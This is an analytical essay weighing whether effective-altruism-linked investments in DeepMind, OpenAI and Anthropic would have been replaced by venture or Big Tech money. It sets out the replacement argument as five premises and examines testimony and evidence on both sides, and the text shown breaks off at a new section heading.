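# Would Big Tech and Venture Capital Have Funded the AI Labs Anyway?

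## The investments in dispute and what it means to call them replaceable

Between the early 2010s and 2022, several rich individuals and foundations with ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement, helped fund three young AI companies. DeepMind started in London in 2010, and Google bought it in January 2014. OpenAI started in San Francisco in 2015 as a non-profit and later released ChatGPT. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in early 2021. All three became frontier labs, organisations that train general AI models at or near the highest capability of their day. Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, as Pollard reported in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026).

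Many of these funders regard advanced AI as a possible danger to humanity, so critics ask why they financed companies that build it. A common reply is that the money made little difference, because large technology companies and venture funds (which buy stakes in young companies hoping for a large gain) would have invested instead, and the labs would have developed much as they did. This replacement argument is a factual claim about what would have happened without the money. It often comes with a moral claim that nobody does much wrong by supplying money that someone else would have supplied. Evidence for the factual claim does not settle the moral one.

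### Why people worried about AI paid for AI labs

Effective altruism took shape around 2010, largely among philosophers and donors in Oxford. The Centre for Effective Altruism defines it as drawing on "evidence and reason to find the most effective ways to help others" (quoted in Shultz, 2026, *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*). In practice this means comparing causes by how much good another dollar would do. This led some donors to malaria nets and farm animals, and others to risks that could end or cripple civilisation, including AI. Some members "earn to give", which The Next Web's *Tech IPOs could deliver tens of billions to effective-altruist philanthropy* describes as pursuing maximum wealth specifically to donate it. The best-known of them was Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and whose conviction for fraud nearly brought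 the movement down.

Open Philanthropy gave the fullest early account of why such a donor would fund an AI lab. The Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna fund this grant-maker through their foundation, Good Ventures, and it is now called Coefficient Giving, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk, one of its grantees. In March 2017 it published its reasons for recommending $30 million to OpenAI (Open Philanthropy 2017). It wanted to be close to one of the few companies that were explicitly trying to build transformative AI and employed top researchers, and it judged that OpenAI and DeepMind fit that description best. It thought such companies would shape the conditions for safety research and lend the subject legitimacy. It also thought that if transformative AI arrived within twenty years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over events than any group that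 worked only on risk.

The grant came with a seat on OpenAI's board for Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, who planned to visit the office about once a week. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than the money, and noted that OpenAI had significant revenue from other sources. So the grant had a purpose even if the money was entirely replaceable, because Open Philanthropy could gain influence without increasing OpenAI's budget.

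Moskovitz later gave a similar reason for buying shares in Anthropic, where he also served as a non-voting board observer. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) reproduces a New York Times report of his statement that he and Tuna had invested "to promote safety, not racing" and that Anthropic and the other frontier companies should slow down. The couple moved their stake into a nonprofit in early 2025, so they will not profit personally from selling it. This answers a suspicion about their motive but does not show what effect their money had in 2021.

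### How a young company raises money

An invented AI lab called Larkspur illustrates the financial terms. Its founders, two researchers, spend $500,000 a month and have $1 million in the bank. Their runway, the time until the cash runs out at their current rate of spending, is two months. They then hold a funding round, a single sale of shares to investors. The first round is called the seed, and the next ones are Series A, Series B and so on. In the seed round, an investor named Ana pays $6 million for a quarter of Larkspur. That price values the whole company at $24 million including her cash (post-money) or $18 million excluding it (pre-money). Larkspur now has $7 million and a runway of 14 months.

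A year later, a venture fund invests $30 million at a pre-money valuation of $90 million. The fund now owns a quarter of the company, $30 million out of $120 million. Ana's share falls from 25% to 18.75%, but on paper her $6 million has become $22.5 million. If she now sells her shares to somebody else, that is a secondary sale, and Larkspur receives nothing.

The counterfactual is what would have happened if Ana had not invested, which nobody can observe. Suppose a venture fund would have offered Larkspur $4 million four months later. If the founders could have made two months of cash last four, for instance by working unpaid, then Ana's $6 million gave the lab $4 million four months sooner and $2 million it would not otherwise have had. Economists would say her investment had an additionality of one third, because $2 million of the $6 million was new money for the lab. If the founders could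 not have stretched the cash, Larkspur would have closed after two months, before the fund made its offer. The fund is equally willing to invest in both cases, so whether it could have replaced Ana depends on whether the lab could have survived until the offer came.

### The money in question

Four transactions make up most of the dispute:

| Date | Funder | Amount | Lab | Form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
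| Before January 2014 | Jaan Tallinn, through his investment fund | Unpublished; about 1% of the company in the end | DeepMind | Shares (Series B and C) |
| March 2017 | Open Philanthropy | $30 million, at $10 million a year | OpenAI | Grant, with a board seat |
| May 2021 | Tallinn (lead investor), Moskovitz, the Center for Emerging Risk Research, Eric Schmidt, James McClave and others | $124 million in all | Anthropic | Shares (Series A) |
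| 2021 or 2022 | FTX | About $500 million of a $580 million round | Anthropic | Shares (Series B) |

The DeepMind figure comes from Tallinn himself. When Anthropic (2021) announced its $124 million Series A, it named the main investors but not how much each put in, so outsiders can't tell how much came from Moskovitz and how much from Schmidt. The date of the FTX investment is also unsettled. Blockworks' *FTX can sell its Anthropic stake, judge rules* puts it in 2021, whereas Anthropic announced the round in 2022. The date matters because venture funding peaked in 2021 and fell during 2022, so a substitute for the $500 million would have been easier to find before the fall.

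Bankman-Fried led the Series B, and Anthropic also listed Tallinn, McClave, the Center for Emerging Risk Research and two of Bankman-Fried's colleagues, Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh, as investors. The company had about 40 staff, so the $580 million round came to roughly $14.5 million per employee. Commenters in the online discussion *If FTX is liquidated, who ends up controlling Anthropic?* cited a press report of a $4 billion valuation and inferred that the Series B investors together held about 14%. Dividing $580 million by $4 billion gives the correct share if the valuation was post-money, but if it was pre-money, the share was 12.7%.

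Unlike the other payments, the one to OpenAI was a grant, because OpenAI was then a non-profit and had no shares to sell. A grant gives the donor no ownership or return, so the donor can't also argue, as an investor in Anthropic can, that the profits will pay for safety work later.

### Who counts as EA-linked

EA-linked money comes from funders in or close to effective altruism. "Close to" can include funders with only loose ties to the movement. These funders fall into three groups.

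Open Philanthropy, Good Ventures, Moskovitz, Bankman-Fried and the colleagues who invested with him were plainly inside the movement. So was the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a much less well-known Swiss nonprofit. It took the name Polaris Ventures in July 2022, when it had assets of around $200 million, according to EA Forum's *Polaris Ventures*. It is now called Macroscopic Ventures, and EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures* lists Anthropic's Series A and Series B among its past investments, alongside grants for research on AI conflict and AI welfare.

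Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who co-founded the file-sharing service Kazaa and then Skype, is a separate case. Fortune (2020) judged that he had arguably done more than any other technology investor to address the threat from AI. His worry about AI came first, and he did not get it from effective altruism. He funds many of the same organisations as the movement's donors, but he makes his own decisions about what to fund.

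The inclusion of Elon Musk, Peter Thiel and Schmidt is open to dispute. Musk has warned about AI for years, held shares in DeepMind and was a founding donor of OpenAI. Thiel gave early money to research on AI risk, but his stake in DeepMind belonged to Founders Fund, an ordinary venture firm. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and he appears on such lists mainly because he joined Anthropic's Series A. (McClave invested in both Anthropic rounds, but the announcements give only his name.)

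| Who counts | DeepMind | OpenAI | Anthropic, first two rounds ($704 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funders inside effective altruism | None | $30 million | About $500 million from FTX, plus unpublished sums from Moskovitz, the Center for Emerging Risk Research and others |
| The same, plus Tallinn | About 1% of the shares | $30 million | The same, plus Tallinn's unpublished sums in both rounds |
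| The same, plus Musk, Thiel and Schmidt | More than 28% of the shares | $30 million, plus Musk's donations | The same, plus Schmidt's unpublished sum |

The total invested in OpenAI and Anthropic varies less than one might expect with what is counted. FTX and Open Philanthropy alone account for $530 million. Counting the full grant and both Anthropic rounds brings the total to $734 million, excluding Musk's gifts. FTX supplied about two thirds of the larger sum. In dollar terms, an argument about "EA money" in general is therefore mostly about a single purchase by FTX, which later went bankrupt, and it need not apply to the smaller, earlier payments.

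DeepMind is where the definition makes the most difference. Pulse's *Peter Thiel's fund owned more shares than DeepMind's cofounders* reports from company filings that Founders Fund held 4,490,487 of 16,406,358 shares when Google bought the lab for around $600 million. That is 27%. If every share fetched the same price, the holding brought in about $164 million, against perhaps $6 million for Tallinn's. (These are values at the sale. The sums originally invested were smaller.)

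The choice of definition also affects the replacement argument. If Thiel counts as an ordinary venture capitalist, then DeepMind's largest outside shareholder is evidence that venture capital would back an AI lab in its first years, which supports the argument. If he counts as EA-linked, the EA-linked total is far larger, and the same investment no longer shows that anyone else was willing to invest. The same is true, on a smaller scale, of Schmidt's part in the Series A. A critic who widens the definition makes the movement look more responsible for funding the labs and also excludes some of the investors who might have replaced it. A defender who narrows the definition benefits from the opposite effects. A claim about EA-linked money is therefore hard to assess unless it names the funder.

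### The argument in five premises

Written out, the replacement argument depends on all of the following.

1. Other capital existed. Investors outside effective altruism had enough money, and enough appetite for risk, to pay for an AI lab without a product. Disputes about the size of venture funds and corporate research budgets belong here, and the answer for 2010 may differ from the answer for 2021.
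2. It would have gone to these founders. Investors would have chosen this team over others, and the team would have accepted their terms. The quarrels over DeepMind's search for backers, OpenAI's other donors and the venture firms that turned Anthropic down are mostly about this.
3. It would have come on a similar date. People who think that early backing changed which labs existed, and when, are denying this premise. It matters most for money that starts a lab, since a lab with customers or a long runway can usually wait.
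4. It would have come in similar amounts. This is the main question about FTX, because few investors of any kind were writing cheques for $500 million to companies with 40 staff. Economists' research on crowding out, the fall in other people's contributions that one funder's contribution causes, bears on it as well.
5. It would have had similar effects on the lab. Board seats, voting rights, research priorities and the reputation that a backer lends all come under this heading, so it is the premise at issue in arguments about the conditions that mission-driven funders attach.

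If all five premises hold, the labs would have developed much as they did without these investors. The moral dispute starts only after that point, because some people deny that investors may defend an investment by saying someone else would have made it, and they can deny this while accepting all five premises.

The conclusion needs all five premises, so moderate doubts about each one compound. Someone who gives each premise a 90% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give the whole argument about 59%. At 80% each, it drops to about 33%. These numbers are illustrations, and they treat each premise as either true or false, when "similar" comes in degrees. A lab that gets four fifths of the money six months late has had most of its funding replaced. Whether the missing fifth and the delay matter depends on what the lab was doing during those months and who its rivals were.

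People often use evidence for one premise as if it supported the others. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Silicon Valley’s big money is about to get a lot bigger* (2026) reports that Anthropic had raised more than $130 billion from roughly 300 investors, some of whom bought their shares in secondary sales. The $704 million from the first two rounds is about half of one percent of that total. Most of the $130 billion arrived after Anthropic had products and revenue, so it shows that capital was available to Anthropic in the mid-2020s. It is weak evidence of what a newly founded company could have raised in the spring of 2021, and the comparison doesn't show that the early money was trivial.

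The same article contains the best-known evidence on the other side. Venture firms at first dismissed Anthropic as a science project, and more than 20 of them rejected its pitch, according to Anjney Midha, who invested in the company. People in effective altruism circles invested first. The venture firms had money, so their refusals are evidence against the second premise but not the first. It is hard to say how much they count, because founders often hear many refusals before one acceptance, and one is enough. Midha's account also makes the early believers, himself included, look far-sighted. And Spark Capital, a conventional venture firm, led a round in 2023, only about two years after the Series A. Whether Anthropic could have survived a two-year delay depends on what money the founders would have had in the meantime.

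The order in which investors arrived doesn't show who was willing to invest. Anthropic's founders already knew the EA-linked investors well, and founders may take money from friends first even when strangers would also invest. When Open Philanthropy announced its OpenAI grant in 2017, it disclosed that Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, was one of its technical advisers and shared a house with Karnofsky. It also disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela, now Anthropic's president. These ties make it more likely that the EA-linked investors were simply convenient, but also that they offered something strangers would not have.

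That second possibility is a problem for anyone who defends the investments on two grounds. Defenders often say both that the labs would have grown just as fast without the money and that the money made them safer. Both claims can be true only if the fifth premise is false, because a backer who bought influence over safety changed the lab in a way that an ordinary venture fund would not have. Such a defender has to drop the claim that the labs would have turned out much as they did, and show that the money changed their conduct without affecting how fast they grew.

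## The case that other investors would have paid

Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's Series A, argued in September 2025 that in most alternative scenarios venture firms would have backed the company from its first day, as they backed other companies started by former OpenAI staff. He was writing in an online discussion of an essay by Remmelt Ellen, a critic of the AI companies. Ellen had argued that Anthropic's founders sped up AI while promising safety, and that billionaires allied with the safety community had helped pay for it. Tallinn replied that critics usually assume, wrongly, that AI would not have happened without his investments, or not nearly as fast. He wrote that prominent AI founders "have no trouble raising funds".

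Ellen suggested that Anthropic's founders would have had a harder time without Tallinn and Moskovitz. Tallinn replied that they "certainly would not have had harder time setting up the company" or raising as much money, "perhaps even at a better valuation". He guessed that the founders did not want the profit motive of venture capital to play a big part in their early strategy. Ellen then conceded that venture firms were already interested enough, the year before ChatGPT, that Anthropic would probably have raised a few hundred million dollars anyway.

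That concession easily covers the $124 million Series A, but it may not cover the $704 million raised in the first two rounds combined. Tallinn distinguished between the rounds, pointing out that FTX bought its non-voting shares later, "after the company was well on its way". He also became more confident during the exchange, going from "most" alternative worlds to "certainly" without citing a rival offer in between.

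He had made this argument before he made it to Ellen. In a 2023 Semafor interview, *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups*, he said his philosophy was to "displace money that doesn't care", which makes sense only if other investors would have provided the money without him.

### Capital, founders and small sums

Part of the case is that AI had plenty of capital available, no matter which investor declined. On the Manifold podcast in April 2026, the host, physicist Steve Hsu, described to Tallinn a loop in which capital pays for technology and technology attracts more capital, whatever any one person does. Tallinn said he had been using the same framework. He estimated spending on AI infrastructure, including energy, at roughly $1 trillion a year. At that rate, spending would match Anthropic's entire Series A in about 65 minutes.

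But that is the 2026 rate, and the founders were raising money in the spring of 2021. Ellen's concession is about the right period, and an admission from an opponent usually deserves some weight. He gave no figures, though, and he made it just after reading Tallinn's account, so it is hardly independent evidence.

The founders' record is a better reason to believe Tallinn. Anthropic's founding team included leading researchers on GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Yasmin Razavi of Spark Capital, who led a $450 million round in May 2023, told Forbes that investing was "a big leap of faith, but this was the team that built GPT-3". The founders already had that record in 2021. If it could persuade a venture firm to write the largest cheque in its history in 2023, it might have persuaded one to write a smaller cheque two years earlier.

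By her own account, Razavi wrote two long memos to persuade her partners, even though ChatGPT had already made language models famous. In 2021, many investors may not have understood what the credential meant. According to 20VC's *Anj Midha on Investing $300M into Anthropic* (2026), 21 of the 22 venture capitalists in Midha's story said no. Most of them asked him what GPT-3 was, according to an online summary of the interview, *The Early Days of Anthropic & How 21 of 22 VCs Rejected It*.

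Midha says venture firms turned down the first round, while Tallinn says the founders preferred other investors. Both could be partly true, since founders who hear many refusals may come to value investors who share their aims. But "no trouble raising funds" is hard to reconcile with 21 refusals, unless the founders also had offers that Midha did not arrange.

The remaining argument is that EA-linked sums were small compared with other funding. This is true if they are compared with everything Anthropic has raised since its first two rounds, but not within those rounds, where FTX's purchase alone was four times the entire Series A. Tallinn's argument is stronger for the Series A, because more investors can afford part of $124 million than can afford $500 million.

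### Did the lab have all the money it wanted?

Displacement also requires that the founders wanted to raise only a limited amount. If Anthropic wanted only $124 million, every dollar from Tallinn replaced one of someone else's, provided another investor was willing. But if it wanted $500 million and could find only $124 million, a willing venture firm would have invested alongside Tallinn, and his refusal would have left the company with less.

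The summary of Midha's interview points to the second case. It says the founders hoped for $500 million and settled for about $100 million. If that is right, the available money limited the size of the round, and most of what the first investors paid was additional. But the summary is a shaky source. It lists Bankman-Fried and Amazon among the backers who rescued the first round, though Bankman-Fried invested in the Series B and Amazon first invested in 2023. FTX also later paid $500 million, so that figure may belong to a different round.

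Tallinn's remark about a better valuation also creates a problem for his own side. At twice the valuation, $124 million would have bought half as large a share of the company. So if venture firms would have paid more, Anthropic's founders gave up a larger share than they had to in order to have Tallinn and his co-investors. People rarely do that if they consider the two sources of money interchangeable.

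Dario Amodei's statement fits this reading. When Anthropic announced the round, he welcomed investors who supported the company's mission and said it expected to focus on research in the near term. Chief executives routinely praise new investors, so this is weak evidence. But together with Tallinn's guess about the profit motive, it suggests that a venture-funded Anthropic might have had to look for customers sooner. A stronger case that other investors would have paid, and paid more, therefore weakens the case that their money would have had the same effects.

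### Karnofsky on a substitute for OpenAI

Holden Karnofsky, who took the OpenAI board seat that came with Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant, has made a different claim about replacement. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in January 2023, he guessed that without OpenAI another company would be doing similar work, and said OpenAI was probably much more interested in the risks of advanced AI than that company would be. Dwarkesh Patel had asked him about the risk that his giving does harm, and mentioned the grant as an example that people had raised. Karnofsky agreed that "all else being equal, AI advancing faster gives us less time to prepare", and that this is bad, but he did not think it was the only consideration. He said OpenAI had also done good things and set important precedents.

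Tallinn imagines the same lab with other investors, whereas Karnofsky imagines another lab. Karnofsky's argument requires only that some other group would have built similar systems, even if nobody had replaced the $30 million or liked OpenAI's founders. But he also expects that this group would have cared less about risk, so he claims that things would have turned out worse.

He did not say when the substitute would have arrived, which matters a great deal given his own view of speed. If a rival lab had reached the same point three months later, the world would have had almost no extra time to prepare, but a delay of three years might have been worth more than OpenAI's greater interest in safety.

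The guess also concerns OpenAI as a whole, which already existed and had other donors when Open Philanthropy made its grant. The effect of the grant itself depends on how much faster OpenAI moved with $30 million more, which Karnofsky did not estimate. He said instead that much of the grant was about taking part in OpenAI's early decisions and "was not just about boosting them", which leaves open that boosting OpenAI was part of the aim.

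Tallinn takes a similar view of companies. He told Manifold that a lab that slows down on its own drops out of the race while the others continue. In the same interview he said that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, once planned to build a comfortable lead, then stop and use the time to make AI safer. In Tallinn's telling, that plan failed once OpenAI appeared, followed by Anthropic, xAI and others. So he thinks that removing one lab from a crowded field changes little, but also that the arrival of new labs made a careful strategy impossible. These views are compatible, but together they mean it matters more whether other investors would have replaced his money. If Anthropic would have started anyway, his investment did not add a competitor, but otherwise, by his own account, it helped to close off one of the more hopeful plans.

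### What venture money could not have supplied

Tallinn allowed one exception in his exchange with Ellen. He wrote that being able to point to "aligned" investors had plausibly helped Anthropic with its first hires, though this was unclear to him. Some of his later remarks suggest that the effect could be large. He told Manifold that AI researchers are more willing to follow leaders who take the dangers seriously. He cited the billions that Mark Zuckerberg paid to attract talent to Meta as at least some evidence that dismissing the risk costs a company money.

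If a reputation for caution helps that much in hiring, investors whose backing gave a very young company that reputation provided more than money. How much Anthropic gained this way is uncertain. Its founders had worked on AI safety themselves and knew many of the people they wanted to hire, so they may have needed little help from an investor's reputation.

Ellen also asked what would have happened if the whole community of people worried about AI had turned against starting another lab. Anthropic might then have lost a large part of its base of support, which included engineers as well as investors. Tallinn's answer about funding covers the case in which he and Moskovitz don't invest, but not the case in which researchers stay away too, which a venture firm can't easily make up for. Ellen granted that by refusing, the community would have alienated the founders and lost both its influence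 over them and the financial gains.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for early work on digital money, turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic, partly to avoid signalling approval of its plans. Anthropic raised its money anyway. This fits Tallinn's claim for one investor acting alone, but it is little evidence of what would have happened if all the investors had refused.

### Evidence that does not rest on the investors' word

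Nearly all of this testimony comes from people who funded the labs. If other investors would have replaced them, Tallinn bears less responsibility for Anthropic, and Karnofsky was defending his own grant. Tallinn told Manifold that financial interest is the most obvious reason people dismiss AI's risks, and it could also bias investors when they judge the effects of their own investments.

Tallinn isn't simply an advocate for the industry. He led Anthropic's first round but declined a board seat, which he saw as a conflict of interest with his other work. *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training* (Dina, 2026) reports that in December 2026 he called for a halt to AI training. This makes him more believable about his motives, but it doesn't mean he knew what others might have offered in 2021, and he presented his account of the founders' thinking as his own "model" of them.

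Written offers would be the best evidence, because they don't depend on anyone's memory. If a venture firm sent Anthropic's founders terms for $100 million in the spring of 2021 and they declined, Tallinn is right about the first round. The firms that said no may also have kept notes, which would show whether they disliked the price, the founders' plans or the whole idea of a research lab without a product. Those notes would have been written before anyone knew how Anthropic would turn out.

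The share price is easier to find but harder to interpret, because a low price in the Series A could mean either that the founders gave a discount to investors they trusted, as Tallinn's remark about valuation implies, or that nobody else was bidding. Only a high price would clearly indicate competition for the shares.

Another test is to look at similar founders who had no EA-linked backers. Tallinn did not name the OpenAI offshoots he had in mind. Two of the best-funded, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab, started in 2024 and 2025, after investors had seen ChatGPT succeed, so they are weaker evidence of what investors would have done earlier. A closer match is Adept, which a former OpenAI vice-president and two well-known Google researchers launched in 2022, before ChatGPT, with $65 million of venture money. That is good evidence that venture firms would back such a team,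 though the amount was only about half of Anthropic's Series A. A full list of the researchers who left leading labs between 2019 and late 2022 to start their own, including those who tried to raise money and failed, would be more informative than any investor's recollections.

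## The case that early backing changed which labs existed and when

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, thinks that the people most worried about AI did a great deal to create DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. In January 2023 his organisation, Lightcone, was closing a shared office in Berkeley for people working on AI risk and related causes, and someone asked him why he thought the office might have done harm. He replied in Habryka and Pace (2023), *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*, that ideas about AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), along with the effective altruism and rationality communities, had "played a pretty substantial role" in founding the three labs. He thought this had made advanced AI arrive considerably sooner. He would have preferred a world with none of them, though he said he was quite uncertain.

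This passage is about ideas and people and doesn't mention investors, though readers often cite it as a claim about funding. Habryka reasoned that people who worried about AI had produced a large share of the progress towards it, which suggested that the progress depended on them. He also gave an explanation he thought somewhat less likely, that the community attracts clever people who are open to strange ideas, and such people may be better at AI research.

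Habryka did guess that the community's research had caused a huge rise in AI investment by removing an obstacle to selling language models. Researchers worried about safety had helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. If he is right, this work drew in far more money than the community's donors ever gave.

In April 2023, the economist Tyler Cowen quoted Habryka's claim in a Marginal Revolution post, *EA, AI, and the rationality community*. He accepted that the movement's influence was remarkable but didn't regret it, and argued that nobody would take a serious interest in AI safety without AI progress. So people who disagree about whether the labs are good for the world can agree that the movement helped create them. But Cowen offered no new evidence that it did.

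### Separating money from people and ideas

A few months later, Remmelt Ellen (2023) published a forum post titled *What did AI Safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs lead to?* He listed the investments in DeepMind and Anthropic and the grant to OpenAI, and asked what would have happened without them. He listed indirect support separately, including job recommendations from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, a 2015 conference that Musk attended before co-founding OpenAI, and the event where DeepMind's founders pitched to Peter Thiel. Ellen suggested starting with the grants, because discussion of indirect support easily becomes "vague and speculative".

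One person who answered him thought the indirect effects were much larger. They guessed that people with effective altruist motives had brought advanced AI forward by six months to three years by working at OpenAI. They thought the $30 million itself had done relatively little, and that most of those people would have worked there without it. The respondent was defending the grant as a cheap way to gain useful influence, so their large estimate of the harm done by staff is more convincing than their small estimate for the money.

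In another online discussion, two people disagreed about OpenAI's founding. One said that ideas about AI catastrophe had made it over 50% more likely (a rise from 40% to 60%, say). The other put the increase at perhaps 5%, and called Open Philanthropy's money a small and easily replaced part of what OpenAI raised. The first person had already conceded that OpenAI might have started without that money. Their disagreement was about the influence of the ideas, and someone who gives the movement most of the credit for OpenAI can still accept that other funders would have replaced the grant.

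### The first money, and money that arrives in time

Ellen made a stronger claim in his September 2025 essay on Anthropic's founders, that the $30 million kept OpenAI afloat after Musk, its biggest backer, left. He described the early OpenAI as a non-profit "bleeding cash" on some of the industry's most sought-after researchers.

If so, a small grant could have had very large consequences, because Microsoft, OpenAI's next big backer, almost declined to invest. Ellen quotes the journalist Karen Hao's account of the negotiations over Microsoft's $1 billion investment in 2019. Microsoft's other leaders were in favour, but Bill Gates was unimpressed by OpenAI's robots and its game-playing AI. He wanted a model that could digest books and answer questions about them. In April 2019 a few researchers flew to Seattle to show him an enlarged version of GPT-2, OpenAI's language model at the time, and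 it persuaded him just enough for the deal to go through. To give that demonstration, OpenAI had to still be in business and working on language models two years after the grant.

However, Ellen doesn't show that OpenAI would have failed without the grant, and OpenAI had other revenue. With less money, OpenAI might also have dropped its robots and kept its language models, in which case the Microsoft deal would still have happened.

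Ellen also draws on Hao's book for evidence that other investors were unwilling to invest. A Chinese researcher told Hao that no team in China, however good, would have received $1 billion to build a technology without clearly explaining what it was for. Hao concluded that even in Silicon Valley, other companies and investors did not put very large sums into scaling up language models until ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. After GPT-3 came out, Jeff Dean, then Google's head of research, urged his division to pool its computing power for one giant model, but the company's leaders did not take up the idea.

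This is good evidence that money and expertise were not enough, since Google had plenty of both. But it concerns sums far larger than $30 million or $124 million. Microsoft is also an exception, because it invested more than three years before ChatGPT. An Anthropic employee who replied to Ellen called Hao unreliable about that company, without giving details.

The case for Anthropic depends more on timing. One of those who left OpenAI to start it told Hao that "we're on a clock", because each new generation of models would cost more to train. A lab that started a year later would have needed more money to reach the same position, and could have run short. Anthropic trained its first version of Claude in the spring of 2022. A year later it told investors that its next model would cost $1 billion over 18 months. By then investors could judge a company with a working model, which its early backers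 had helped pay for.

But founders in a hurry are also less likely to wait for investors they like. If Tallinn and Moskovitz had declined, the same urgency might have led the founders to take a venture firm's money, even on terms they disliked.

Of the four disputed transactions, only Anthropic's Series A was clearly a lab's first outside money. Tallinn invested in DeepMind at its Series B and C, though Ellen's 2023 post called that investment seed money. OpenAI was more than a year old when it received its grant, and FTX bought into a company that already had staff and cash. The argument about first money therefore fits Anthropic's Series A best, though Ellen's concession to Tallinn about venture money applies to that round.

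### What a backer's name is worth

Critics also argue that respected backers bring in other people. Wei Dai, who declined to invest in Anthropic's first round, wrote that the company had invited people from effective altruist and rationalist circles to invest, apparently to gain their implicit endorsement. He had considered whether it wanted their oversight instead, but as he recalled, investors like him would have held their shares through a separate vehicle whose manager cast all the votes and was not known for worrying much about AI risk.

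Someone else in that discussion told Dai that his money would have been trivial beside Anthropic's other funding, so refusing it made no difference. Another participant objected that most of Anthropic's early staff had joined because safety-minded people seemed to approve of the company, so a very large part of its value depended on their approval. On this view, the size of an investor's cheque is a poor measure of the investor's effect.

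*Do Startups Benefit from Their Investors' Reputation?* (Bernstein, Mehta, Townsend and colleagues, 2022) tested part of this idea with an experiment on AngelList Talent, a job site for start-ups. The site randomly chose which job seekers would see that a given company had a top-tier investor. According to NBER's *Track Record of Startups' Investors Draws Potential Workers* (2022), those who saw this were 26% more likely to click for details, 36% more likely to start an application and 67% more likely to submit one. The effect was stronger for younger companies. Telling job seekers that a company had recently raised money had no effect.

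The experiment is strong evidence that a backer's reputation attracts applicants, although more applications don't necessarily mean more hires. It is weaker evidence that Anthropic needed these particular backers. The investors in the experiment were venture capitalists with successful records, so a famous venture firm could have given Anthropic the same advantage in recruiting ordinary engineers. The critics' argument holds only if some researchers would have joined a lab backed by Tallinn and Moskovitz but not one backed by, say, Sequoia.

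Such people may well have existed. The employee who criticised Hao joined in 2021 because he thought Anthropic "an extraordinarily good way to help make AI go well for humanity". But he didn't mention its investors, and people in his position could judge the founders directly.

The evidence is less favourable to the critics on whether early backers attract later ones. *Attracting Early-Stage Investors*, by Bernstein, Korteweg and Laws, describes an experiment that sent nearly 17,000 emails about start-ups seeking money to 4,500 active investors on AngelList, varying at random what each email revealed. The average investor responded strongly to information about the founding team, but not to the names of existing lead investors or to signs that the business was already growing. This supports Tallinn's view that Anthropic's founders could have raised money on their own record. However, investors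 deciding whether to put $100 million into a research lab may behave differently from the average AngelList user, and they have more time to ask who else is investing.

### How one more lab speeds up the others

Even if the money only helped one more lab to start, that lab could have changed what its rivals did. In 2023 Holden Karnofsky proposed building a successful and careful AI lab as one way to reduce AI risk. A critic replied online that such a lab would speed up the race, and distrusted arguments of the form "but others would have done this bad thing anyway" because they assume too much certainty about what would have happened otherwise. A new competitor's effects are hard to predict. It shows investors that a newcomer can compete, which draws in more of them, and each feature it releases puts pressure on its rivals to respond.

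Karnofsky expected one more lab to matter little in a field with many players. The critic thought the field had far fewer, with only OpenAI and Anthropic having released models at the highest level by mid-2023. Without Anthropic, the critic argued, OpenAI could have waited longer before releasing new models. The critic guessed that Anthropic had brought advanced AI forward by three to five months, mostly because ChatGPT and GPT-4 had probably come out earlier than they would have without it.

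Karnofsky thought this confused the date of a product with the date of the technology. He argued that if OpenAI had held ChatGPT back for a few months, research would have continued, because the leading labs already had enough money to work at close to full speed, and GPT-4 would have been just as impressive when it appeared. Politicians would also have started paying attention later, which matters to anyone who hopes regulation will slow AI down. The critic replied that earlier products bring in talent and investment earlier, so the gains compound.

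I expect Karnofsky is closer to the truth on this point, since the critic gave no evidence for the size of the compounding.

Karnofsky conceded, however, that in mid-2022 he was much more negative about starting a careful lab and worried that it would speed up AI development. He became less negative because ChatGPT had already set off the race. The disputed investments all came before ChatGPT, when by his account the danger of speeding up AI was greater.

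The critic's figure of three to five months also measures the effect of Anthropic's existence, which is larger than the effect of its early funding. If there was a one in five chance that Anthropic would never have started without its first investors, their money accounts for an expected 0.6 to 1 month of that. If venture firms would certainly have stepped in, the expected effect is zero, unless their money would have come later or produced a different kind of company.

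### Whether to count the safety movement too

In 2026 a grant-maker at Coefficient Giving argued for "capacity-building", which means recruiting and training people to work on catastrophic risks. A commenter replied that this kind of work had, loosely speaking, led to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. If those labs count, the commenter wrote, capacity-building has probably done much more harm than good so far, though it wasn't clear that they should count.

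Habryka thought this plausible but not obvious. He answered that anyone who counts harms so broadly has to count benefits just as broadly. The benefits include a group of people who have long worried publicly about AI for altruistic reasons, and whom others now consult to understand it. He thought this might outweigh the harm from the labs' acceleration. The grant-maker agreed. She doubted that people would have used the extra time well if AI had developed more slowly, because they would have faced the same risks with less warning. Her team gave away over $150 million in 2025, largely for this kind of work, so she had a stake in the answer.

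Habryka's rule is fair for judging whether the whole movement has been good for the world, but it is a much weaker defense of the investments. The books, conferences and research groups that made people take AI risk seriously mostly predate Anthropic's Series A, and they did not depend on Tallinn or Moskovitz buying shares in it. Habryka also distinguishes between parts of the movement. He expects some capacity-building to be very good and some very bad, depending largely on whether it steers people into jobs that reward them for building more powerful AI or for helping others understand what is happening. Someone could therefore give the movement full credit for its warnings and still think that buying shares in a new lab was a mistake.

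## Whether replaceability would justify investing

If Tallinn is right, and venture firms would have given Anthropic the same money at the same time, then his investment neither brought advanced AI closer nor kept a careful lab in business. Full replaceability therefore clears the investors of the main charge against them, but it also takes away their most obvious achievement. To defend the investment, they have to point to something they did as shareholders that their replacements would not have done.

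### What Tallinn hoped to gain

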